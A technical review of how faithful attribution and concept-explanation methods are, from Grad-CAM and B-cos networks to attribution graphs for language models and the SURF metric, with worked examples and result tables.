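- In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers alone and has its own classification head, so it cannot influence the other logits. The top left and bottom right photographs show the same class.
- In DiPart, each photograph has its own head, but the convolutional layers still see across the borders.

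When each method was applied at its usual layer, Grad-CAM scored far higher on GridPG than the gradient-based methods. At the last convolutional layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM, and at the input, Grad-CAM's median score was below 0.25. Nearly all of Grad-CAM's lead over these two methods therefore came from the layer at which people apply it. Rao and colleagues plotted the scores without giving a figure for how much the gap shrank, but they write that differences between some methods "essentially vanish" when the methods are applied at the same layer. RISE still did poorly at every layer, and several relatives of Grad-CAM localised badly on about half of the grids even at the last one.

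The three methods had to tie in ResNet18 because only average pooling and a linear head follow the last convolutional layer. All three therefore compute M(p), and the score ignores negative values, which removes the effect of the ReLU apart from small differences in interpolation. The plain gradient is uniform at this layer, so its GridPG score is fixed at 0.25. In VGG11, max pooling and several dense layers follow the map, so the tie is an empirical result. The level of the tied scores is empirical in both networks, because it depends on where the trained network's evidence for the class lies.

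*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), a journal extension, found the same trends in seven networks. Five of them end in average pooling and a linear head, so the methods could have disagreed at the last layer for substantive reasons only in VGG11 and VGG19.

The last layer is both the deepest and the coarsest, so its advantage may not come from depth alone. Rao and colleagues blurred pixel-level maps and compared them with Grad-CAM at the last layer. The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of GridPG scores, without blurring and with a blur 129 pixels wide on a 448-pixel image.

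| Network | Integrated gradients | Same, blurred | Gradient times input | Same, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

On VGG11, integrated gradients with a wider blur localised better than Grad-CAM while explaining the entire network, so at least part of the last layer's apparent benefit came from the coarseness of its maps. Blurring gradient-times-input maps hardly helped in the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which recentres activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. They saw the same failure when they added batch normalisation to a VGG network.

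DiFull was meant to test faithfulness directly, because any attribution to a disconnected photograph is wrong. Gradient times input and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly at every layer. Those scores also follow from the methods' formulas, since the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. Rao and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, because it cannot check the attributions within the correct quarter.

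Grad-CAM did worse on DiFull than on GridPG, highlighting both photographs of the repeated class although only one could affect the logit. In a ResNet, however, DiFull itself makes this failure possible, because each head pools over a quarter of the map instead of all of it. The gradient is then no longer uniform, and Grad-CAM no longer equals M(p). Grad-CAM at the last layer of an unmodified ResNet18 does not make this error. The result is still a reason for caution with networks that treat positions differently, such as VGG.

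### Tests that delete parts of the image

A deletion test on these maps is tautological only if it removes feature-map cells and tracks the logit. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) came close to this test in *NObSP*. Their method estimates how much each channel contributes to a linear head and builds a heatmap from the positive contributions. They evaluated it on four networks with average pooling and a linear head. To compute a "region deletion" score, they divided the heatmap into patches, masked the highest-ranked first and averaged the fall in the class's probability over ten steps, so a higher score was better.

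The patches are squares of 8 to 32 pixels in the *image*. For a 224-pixel input, a 32-pixel patch is exactly as large as one cell of a 7 × 7 map, but after each masking the network recomputes every cell from the altered picture. Linearity therefore does not determine the score. The results bear this out:

| Method | Mean region deletion score | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.614 | 0.629 |
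| Grad-CAM++ | 0.604 | 0.610 |
| NObSP-CAM | 0.600 | 0.611 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.582 | 0.647 |

Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern in the activations and ignores the class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it still had the highest score with ResNet-18, but it had the lowest with the other three networks. If the test had zeroed cells and measured the logit, no method could have scored higher than Grad-CAM's map before its ReLU. Over all 24 combinations of network and dataset, Grad-CAM's lead over NObSP-CAM was 0.011, which was statistically clear but very small.

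Caicedo and colleagues chose patches because every method scored near zero on a pixel-level correlation, which they attributed to the coarseness of the maps. The choice is reasonable because the maps cannot rank pixels within a cell, but it limits the conclusion to patch-sized regions. The comparison also lacks a random ordering, so it is hard to tell how much of a score near 0.6 any set of masks would have received.

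Two other evaluations from 2026 did include random orderings, each on 200 test images. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.081, against 0.211 for random pixels, and an insertion area of 0.888, against 0.605. *AgroVisNet*, which classifies diseases of crop leaves, reports insertion areas of 0.932 for Grad-CAM and 0.902 for random pixels. It concludes that the highlighted region is enough to support the decision, but random pixels scored nearly as high. Scattered pixels are also a weak control, because removing or restoring them affects a picture differently from removing or restoring a solid region. Using a heatmap from another photograph as the control would show whether Grad-CAM identifies anything beyond the usual position of a hand or leaf.

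A heatmap that is exact for the layer's cells may not rank pixels in the best order. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports pixel-level maps that scored better than the Grad-CAM family on both deletion and insertion. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that masks the image instead of using gradients, overlapped the objects' outlines best, but its deletion area on bird photographs was 0.426, about 2.6 times that of the new method.

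*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that the results also depended on how the deleted regions were replaced. Hiding regions from the network's attention mechanism, which left the image intensities unchanged, separated the explanation methods more clearly than replacing pixels did. Grad-CAM was among the strongest methods that explain a particular class. When the study removed class information from the gradient-based methods and compared them with methods that never had it, the differences became much smaller, so part of the advantage had come from that information.

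## Models that are linear once the input is fixed: B-cos networks and attribution graphs

Contributions can be exact for a whole network, not only for its last layer. B-cos networks multiply their input by a matrix that itself depends on the input, so for any single image the whole network reduces to one weighted sum. Attribution graphs treat a language model the same way on one prompt by holding some of its internal quantities fixed. The contributions then add up exactly to the output, whatever the model has learned. But the weights change when the input changes, so these explanations can fail a deletion test that explanations of a linear head pass automatically.

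### Weights that depend on the input

A network has dynamic linearity if its output equals W(x)x, where W(x) is a matrix that the network computes from the input x. A ReLU without a bias is a simple case, because it multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 otherwise. B-cos networks are image classifiers with this property in every layer. Each unit computes:

output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

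Here ŵ is the unit's weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(ŵ, x) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger B, the output shrinks when the input points away from the weights, which pushes the weights in training to line up with patterns that occur in the data. Moving the cosine next to the weights gives the dynamic-linear form:

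output = w̃(x) · x, where w̃(x) = |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1) · ŵ

The vectors w̃(x) for all the units in a layer form a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives a single matrix for the whole network on that image. Each input's contribution to a logit is its value times its entry for that logit in the matrix, and since there are no biases, these contributions sum exactly to the logit.

A B-cos unit with B = 2 and w = (1, 0) receives the input x = (3, 4). The input has length 5, so its cosine with w is 3/5 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The input-dependent weights are (0.6, 0), which give contributions of 1.8 and 0 that sum exactly to the output. Setting the second component to zero changes the input to (3, 0), which is parallel to w, so the cosine rises to 1 and the output rises to 3. The second component was therefore lowering the output by 1.2, even though its contribution was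 0.

Other attribution methods divide up the same 1.8 differently:

| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos weights | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Shapley value | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The first three rows all satisfy completeness but give different attributions for both inputs. The B-cos weights differ from the gradient because the gradient also includes the change in the cosine. In a ReLU network without biases, the two are the same. No pair of attributions could match the effect of every deletion here, because removing both inputs lowers the output by 1.8, while the effects of removing each one separately add up to 0.6.

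Any function F can be written as an exact sum at any non-zero input, because the weights F(x)·x/|x|² always reproduce F(x). In the example, these weights would give contributions of 0.65 from the first input and 1.15 from the second, which add up exactly but are useless as an explanation. There is more reason to think that the B-cos weights describe the network, because they are the factors it multiplies by in its forward pass. That reason comes from how the network works, and the exact sum adds no evidence for it.

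### Concepts that add up to the logit from any layer

*FaCT*, by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, extends this from pixels to concepts. They took ImageNet-trained B-cos versions of a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer, and inserted a sparse autoencoder at one layer of each. The autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which usually at most 32 are active at each image position. The rest of the network runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations.

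Concept methods on ordinary classifiers leave a residual unexplained, but here the classifier never receives that residual. Everything after the autoencoder is dynamic-linear, so the logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, even when the concepts come from an early layer. In one photograph of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. Inserting the autoencoder lowers the B-cos network's ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points at every layer tested. The contributions describe this modified classifier, and the original network may have used the part of its activations that the autoencoder discards.

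Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also ran concept deletion on 400 test images, eight from each of 50 classes. They removed concepts in order of contribution and compared this with removing them in order of saliency (the plain gradient) or Sobol index. Both the top logit and the overall accuracy fell more steeply when concepts were ordered by contribution, and the advantage was largest at earlier layers. Removing a concept changes the cosines in all the later layers, so neither the B-cos formula nor the exact sum guaranteed this result.

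Both baselines were rather weak, however. Saliency leaves out the coefficients, so it can rank a concept highly even when the concept is absent from the image and deleting it does nothing. The Sobol indices used only 4 sampling designs, compared with 32 in CRAFT, because even 4 required more than 32,000 forward passes per image. Gradient times input or integrated gradients would have been stronger baselines. Deletion curves also depend only on the order in which concepts are deleted, so all four rows of the table above would produce identical curves despite their different numbers.

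At the earliest layer tested, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of concepts that are active on every image, and suggest that these represent the average activation. That makes sense in a model without biases, because something else has to supply whatever is constant across images. In an ordinary linear head, the bias supplies this constant, so it isn't attributed to any concept. Here it appears as large contributions from a few concepts that don't help distinguish one image from another.

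They therefore repeated the test at the early layers, keeping the always-active concepts in place. The sudden collapse disappeared, but the contributions still gave steeper curves than saliency and Sobol indices. This result is more useful than the first, because any method that found the few always-active concepts would have done well in the first test.

The same sums can show how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later layer. In the school bus example, an early concept for curves supplies 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels. Repeating this for every pair of concepts would give a map of how the network computes its answer, and researchers have made such maps for language models.

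### Freezing a language model for one prompt

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Attention layers move information from one token to another. Between these layers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each token separately.

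Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs for the company's Claude models. The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP layers with a large dictionary of sparsely active features, which play the role of concepts. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

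For a given prompt, they then build what they call a local replacement model:

1. The transcoder's features take the place of the MLPs.
2. The attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from each other token, stay fixed at the values they had on this prompt.
3. The denominators in the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, also stay fixed.
4. An error term at each token and layer adds back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

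With these changes, everything between one feature and the next is linear. If a_s is the activation of a source feature s and w_(s→t) is its total weight on a later feature t, then the graph has an edge from s to t of size:

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

Each edge in an attribution graph is a contribution in the same sense as a term in a linear head's sum. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the activation threshold, which is the only kind of nonlinearity left, and the edges into a logit add up to the logit.

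The local replacement model also reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. This match is tautological because the error terms are defined to make up any difference between the two. A transcoder with random weights would also match, with larger error terms. Ameisen and colleagues say that matching outputs does not guarantee matching mechanisms. Without the error terms and the freezing, their best transcoder for the 18-layer model produced the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of a set of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since they chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.

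Freezing attention causes the same kind of problem as the changing cosine in a B-cos unit. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens whose values are 4 and 0. The head's output is 3, and the graph attributes all of it to the first token. But attention weights must add up to 1, so a change to the second token can also change the first token's weight. If removing a feature from the second token lowers its attention score and the weights shift to 0.9 and 0.1, the output rises to 3.6. The graph has no edge for this effect because it holds the attention weights fixed.

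### How much of the graph is error

Error nodes have no interpretation, and they have edges to later features and logits but no incoming edges, so nobody can trace them back to the prompt. They can make up much of a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the features behind the model's refusal. Still, showing the error is better than reporting only μFidelity for concepts in an image classifier, which stays at 1 however large the unexplained part of the logit is.

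Two scores summarise how much of a graph consists of features. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the logits more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the logits that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens through features. (Completeness in the older sense, an exact sum, holds for every graph because the error nodes are part of the sum.)

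Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% of its input from the tokens and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The completeness score is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7)/(1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.76, because it partly counts paths that end in an error. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A set of transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

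These scores depend on the model and the dictionary, so they are not tautological in general, but a graph can get a perfect score without explaining anything. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons, and notes that the replacement score is 1.0 when all the neurons are included. There are no errors because nothing is missing. That graph also has the most nodes, and researchers often find neurons hard to interpret. A replacement score therefore means little without the number of active features. When the paper compared graphs with 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders beat the neurons, but another family of transcoders did not.

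Cancellation can also raise the scores, because they use the absolute sizes of the edges. If a node receives 3 from a feature and 1 from an error node, 75% of its input comes from features. If it receives 10 and −7 from two features and 1 from the same error node, the total is still 4, but the features' share rises to 94%. Training for sparsity should limit this effect, but it could still influence a comparison between two dictionaries.

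Better reconstruction also tends to raise the scores almost automatically, because it shrinks the error nodes. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on the language model Qwen3-8B-Base with a fixed budget of active features shared across layers. Their method left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for the usual method, and used 360 active features per token instead of 452. Its graphs also had higher completeness and replacement scores, which Zhuo and colleagues take as a sign of better circuit-level interpretability. The improvement is real, but the two scores are closer to a second measurement of reconstruction error than to independent evidence about the model's mechanisms.

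The graphs that people read are smaller, and their sums are no longer exact. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while lighter pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential features before pruning.

### Interventions on the original model

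An attribution graph predicts the effects of strengthening or weakening a feature, and researchers can test these predictions by changing the feature in the original model, but part of the test is circular. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them at those values and then run the remaining layers, with attention patterns frozen as in the graph. Suppose the graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the logit of some token. Suppressing A will then suppress B almost regardless of the model, because the experiment changes B through the same fixed linear path that the edge from A to B measures. They write that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The informative results are whether C and the token's logit also change.

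Their case studies mostly passed intervention tests. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

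In a more systematic test over 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and measured the change in each later feature. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to the pair. This is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the pairs that matter, but it somewhat overstates their accuracy. The correlation ignores signs, so it would be the same if the graph confused excitation with inhibition. Some of the pairs were presumably joined by direct edges, whose effects were close to guaranteed. The frozen attention patterns also excluded any effect that works by changing where the model attends.

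Another experiment made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, again with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, so their directions were similar but their sizes already differed noticeably. The discrepancies grew with each further layer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes differ mainly because the normalisation cannot adjust to the change, which is a direct result of the step that made the edges linear.

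Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better and had better graph scores, but on this test they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Someone who chooses a transcoder by its replacement score could therefore get one that predicts the effects of interventions less well.

One possible reason is that a transcoder can take shortcuts. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen path into features in the first layer, and its graph doesn't show the mutual reinforcement. This graph is much easier to read, but if the original model does use that reinforcement, the graph is wrong about how the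 model reaches its answer.

### Explaining where attention goes

Because the graphs take attention patterns as given, their contributions can add up exactly and still leave out the main step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The graph correctly shows that the "Sally" logit gets its input from the earlier "Sally" token, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the more interesting question. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

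Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of the attention scores. A head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a query vector from one token with a key vector from the other. If both residual streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. With x_q and x_k as the residual streams of the two tokens, v_i as the direction of feature i, and W_QK as the head's combined weight matrix:

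score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

This sum is also exact by algebra for any features. It explains a token's score before softmax, but the attention weight depends on how that score compares with the other tokens' scores. A token can get more attention because its own score rose or because another token's fell, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for the second case by hand.

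In the "Aunt Sally" example, the largest terms matched features on the final token with a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on the earlier "Sally". Suppressing that feature only where the relevant heads compute their scores made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict other common names for aunts. In another example, Claude answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to certain heads shifted their attention as predicted and changed the answer to "No". These tests are more convincing than confirming a direct edge, because the attention patterns could change and the predictions could have failed.

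To work out which heads carry each edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, but this made edges through the MLPs nonlinear. The error terms also remain. On the multiple-choice question, they found "correct answer" features on the token for 1945 but couldn't trace how the model had computed them because of error nodes.

Later work has tried to simplify attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained the small language model GPT-2 to use sparser attention. Over ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a few directions in query-key space that a person can name. Both methods could shorten the explanations, but showing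 that an explanation is right still requires an intervention.

### Direct logit attribution and compensation

Direct logit attribution applies the same idea without training any extra network. The final residual stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs. The model normalises this sum and multiplies it by a weight matrix to get the logits. Once the normalisation's scale σ is fixed at its value for the prompt, each component r_c contributes its own share to a token's logit:

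contribution of component c = (r_c · w) / σ

Here w holds the token's output weights. The contributions plus any constant terms add up to the logit for every transformer of this design, trained or untrained.

They can still be wrong about the effect of removing a component, for two reasons. First, the removal changes σ. Suppose the components sum to (3, 4), the output weights are (1, 0) and the normalisation divides by the vector's length. The logit is then 0.6, all of it credited to the component that supplies the 3. Removing the component that supplies the 4 raises the logit to 1. These logits equal the cosines before and after the deletion in the B-cos example.

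Second, removing a component can change what later components contribute. Suppose three components contribute 4, 2 and −1 to a logit of 5. Removing the first should reduce the logit to 1. But if the third component takes the first one's output as input, and contributes 1 instead of −1 without it, the logit falls only to 3. That is half the fall the attribution predicts, even though the original contributions described the sum exactly.

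Kamath and colleagues saw what looks like this kind of compensation in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. To stop the model from repeating the name, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its attention heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suggest that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer starts attending to it, but they leave a detailed study to future work. If they are right, interventions with all attention frozen, like those behind the correlation of 0.72, would make a feature look more important than it is when the model runs normally.

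### Agreement and validity

The examples so far show that contributions can add up exactly and still fail to predict an intervention. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by two conditions that do not mention sums at all:

- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If the predicted and observed changes in the logit are Δ̂ and Δ, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ for some stated tolerance ξ.
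- Validity: the intervention produces a state that the model's training has prepared it for, so its response is not just extrapolation.

Both conditions depend on the chosen set of interventions. If the weights of the B-cos unit stay frozen at (0.6, 0), its contributions predict the effect of every deletion exactly. In the real unit, deleting the second input raises the output by 1.2 when the predicted effect is 0, so agreement requires a tolerance of at least 1.2. Training the unit on examples with the second input missing would make the deletion valid, but the prediction would still be wrong.

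Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. They placed a layer of named concepts directly before the final weight matrix, so each logit is a sum of concept contributions plus a residual that they report separately. They point out that agreement is exact, with ξ = 0, for interventions on the concepts. But this agreement again follows from the linear head, so an untrained Steerling-8B would have it too.

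Agreement is nearly as automatic for its input tokens. A token's importance is measured by occlusion, as the fall in the logit when a mask replaces the token, so by definition it matches the effect of removing any single token. Removing two tokens together would test the scores, because the definition doesn't determine the joint effect.

The training contributes more to validity. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to restore randomly masked tokens, so a masked token is a normal input for it. Most language models never see such a mask in training, so their response to one may be weak evidence about the word it replaced. Madsen and colleagues count an edit to a concept as valid only if it stays within the range of activations that the model has produced or trained on.

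Neither condition tests whether the concepts are named accurately. If the variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, its contribution can correctly predict the effect of every edit while its label misleads the reader. Madsen and colleagues therefore also require that descriptions be accurate and that the named concepts account for enough of the prediction.

The first deletion test in *FaCT* is of doubtful validity when it removes the always-active concepts, because the later layers have probably never received an activation without them. The second test avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer it.

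Many of the interventions on attribution graphs push features further outside their normal range. Features in a cross-layer transcoder are never negative, but Ameisen and colleagues often set them to −1 times their original value, and sometimes −5 times, because setting them to zero changed too little. When they added a feature that was absent from a prompt, they often used values well above its typical activation. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They suggest, plausibly, that strong interventions are necessary because any one group of features captures only part of a mechanism. But the results then show mainly that pushing hard in a feature's direction moves the output the expected way. A test of both agreement and validity would set each feature to a value it takes on some other prompt and compare the size of the effect with the graph's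 prediction.

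## A last-layer test that explanations can fail

A harder test of a last-layer explanation is whether someone could use it to calculate the logit of every class, given the concepts in a photograph and their stated importances but not the head's weights. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) applied this test to seven concept methods in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, and none came close to passing.

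### Calculating the logits from the explanation

Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), turns an explanation into predicted logits with a fixed formula, called a surrogate. For class j, the prediction is:

ŷ_j = b_j + Σ_k α_jk u_jk

Here u_jk is the amount of concept k in the activation, α_jk is the importance the method gives that concept for class j, and b_j is the head's bias. In the simplest case, u_jk is the projection of the activation onto the concept's direction, a · v_jk. NMF methods calculate their coefficients differently, and SURF uses the calculation each method specifies. The formula has no trained parameters, so fitting can't compensate for a poor explanation.

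Kumar and Ahuja compare the predicted outputs with the real ones in two ways:

Logit error = average over images and classes of |y_j − ŷ_j|

Probability error = average over images of ½ Σ_j |p_j − p̂_j|

The probabilities p and p̂ are the softmax of the real and predicted logits. A probability error of 0.2 means 20% of the surrogate's probability would have to move to other classes to match the model's. The two measures complement each other because, with 101 classes, the predicted class makes up less than 1% of the logit error, while softmax makes the probability error depend mostly on the predicted class and its close rivals.

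Unlike μFidelity, SURF also counts whatever the dictionary misses. In the earlier example, an unexplained residual supplied 6 of the 11.4 logit, so the surrogate would predict only 5.4 even with the correct importances.

### What earlier measures leave out

ICE, one of the NMF methods, already measured how well the output can be reproduced from the concepts. It rebuilds the activation from the concept coefficients and passes the result through the model's own head. ConceptSHAP, which searches for concepts that preserve the classifier's accuracy, has a similar measure but trains a small neural network to rebuild the activation.

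Kumar and Ahuja object that neither measure uses the importances, so a method could report any importances and keep its score. Both also check only the predicted or correct class. A reader of the explanation has neither the head's weights nor the trained network, so a good score doesn't show that the reader could work out the prediction from the concepts.

To illustrate the first objection, suppose a class has weights (3, 4) and no bias, and the activation is (2, 1), so the real logit is 10.

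| Concept direction | Stated importance | Logit from SURF's formula | Logit from the rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |

The two calculations agree in the first and third rows, where the stated importance equals the concept's effective weight on the logit. They always agree under this condition when the rebuilt activation is a sum of concept directions, because a linear head multiplies each coefficient in the sum by its effective weight. The ICE measure therefore gives the result that SURF would give if every method stated the right importances.

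Kumar and Ahuja entirely reject other evaluations that delete concepts. They object first that nobody knows how to remove a concept cleanly. Researchers have greyed out pixels, painted over them, zeroed the model's weights and zeroed concept coefficients. Zeroing a coefficient may leave much of the concept behind when directions overlap. For example, two units of the direction (1, 0) and five of (0.8, 0.6) give the activation (6, 3). Removing the first concept leaves (4, 3), which still has a projection of 4 on that concept's direction.

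Deletion can also create activations that never occur in normal use, and a nonlinear network can respond to those unpredictably. In one example from the pixel-attribution literature, researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features from the explanation method. Averaging over realistic replacements would be more accurate than zeroing, but it requires a good model of the data and a lot of computation.

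This second complaint is much weaker at a linear head, which multiplies an impossible activation by the same weights as any other. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) concede that the problem is "muted" at the penultimate layer in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, an earlier version of the work. The better reason to distrust concept deletion there is that the optimal score is known in advance.

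### Randomising the explanation

There is no ground truth for how faithful an explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew. The perfect explanation has one concept per class. Each concept points along the head's weight vector for that class, and its importance is the vector's length. The second explanation keeps these directions but draws the importances at random between 0 and 1. The third uses random directions as well. A sound metric should give the first a perfect score and the others progressively worse ones.

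The classifier was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. The results are averages over ten random seeds. Top-1 agreement is how often the surrogate and the model choose the same class, and rank correlation compares how they order all the classes.

| Explanation | Measure | Top-1 agreement | Rank correlation | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
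| Perfect | ICE | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Perfect | ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | −0.02 | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Perfect | SURF | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | ICE | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | −0.02 | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | SURF | 97.5% | 0.13 | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| All random | ICE | 3.3% | 0.00 | 3.17 | 0.882 |
| All random | ConceptSHAP | 97.6% | 0.02 | 168.2 | 0.125 |
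| All random | SURF | 1.3% | 0.00 | 3.17 | 0.883 |

SURF's perfect score in the third row is tautological. The surrogate has the same form as the linear head, so copying the head's weights into it reproduces the head. The error would be zero even if the head's weights were random. The row is useful only as calibration, because it confirms that any later error comes from the explanation.

The ICE measure's perfect score with random importances is tautological too. If w is a class's weight vector and the concept direction is v = w/|w|, the rebuilt activation is (a · v)v, and the head turns it into:

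w · v (a · v) = |w| (a · v) = w · a

The importance never enters the calculation. Here a perfect score conceals a bad explanation, and SURF detects it.

But the jump from 0 to 0.862 is weaker evidence of randomness than it seems, because importances between 0 and 1 were also too small for this head. On average, the surrogate's error on the correct class's logit was 83% of that logit, so it was probably predicting logits about a sixth of the right size. The fully random explanation, whose logits were close to zero, had a probability error of 0.883, which implies that the model gave its top class a probability of about 0.89. If the rest was spread evenly over the other 100 classes, multiplying every true logit by 0.17 would lower the top probability to about 0.03 and produce a probability error of 0.86, even though that explanation would contain no randomness and would rank every class correctly.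 The clearest sign of random importances in the table is the rank correlation of 0.13.

ConceptSHAP's measure does worst, since it gives the fully random explanation a far lower probability error than the perfect one. The set-up may be partly to blame, because with one concept per class, the network had to rebuild 2,048 activations from a single number. In the 2025 version of the experiment, on a modified ResNet-50, Kumar and colleagues gave a similar network the scores for all the classes, and it reached 95.8% top-1 agreement with a probability error of 0.067. Its logit error was still 4.16, even though the explanation contained everything needed to reproduce the logits exactly. A score that depends on a trained network always partly measures how well that network was trained.

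SURF was the only one of the three measures to pass, but Kumar and Ahuja left deletion metrics out of the comparison. C-Deletion might have passed a version of the test with several concepts per class, because shuffled importances put the concepts in a worse order. With one concept per class there is only one possible order, so C-Deletion could not have detected the shuffling.

### How existing methods scored

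The main benchmark used the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. Among the methods tested, MCD represents a concept as a subspace, which can contain several directions, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that uses an image-segmentation model to find concepts. CDISCO finds directions with singular value decomposition. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a shared dictionary of 505 concepts, equivalent to five per class, and used five at a time.

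| Method | Importance used | Logit error | Probability error | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Not specified | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | Effective weight | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Effective weight | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
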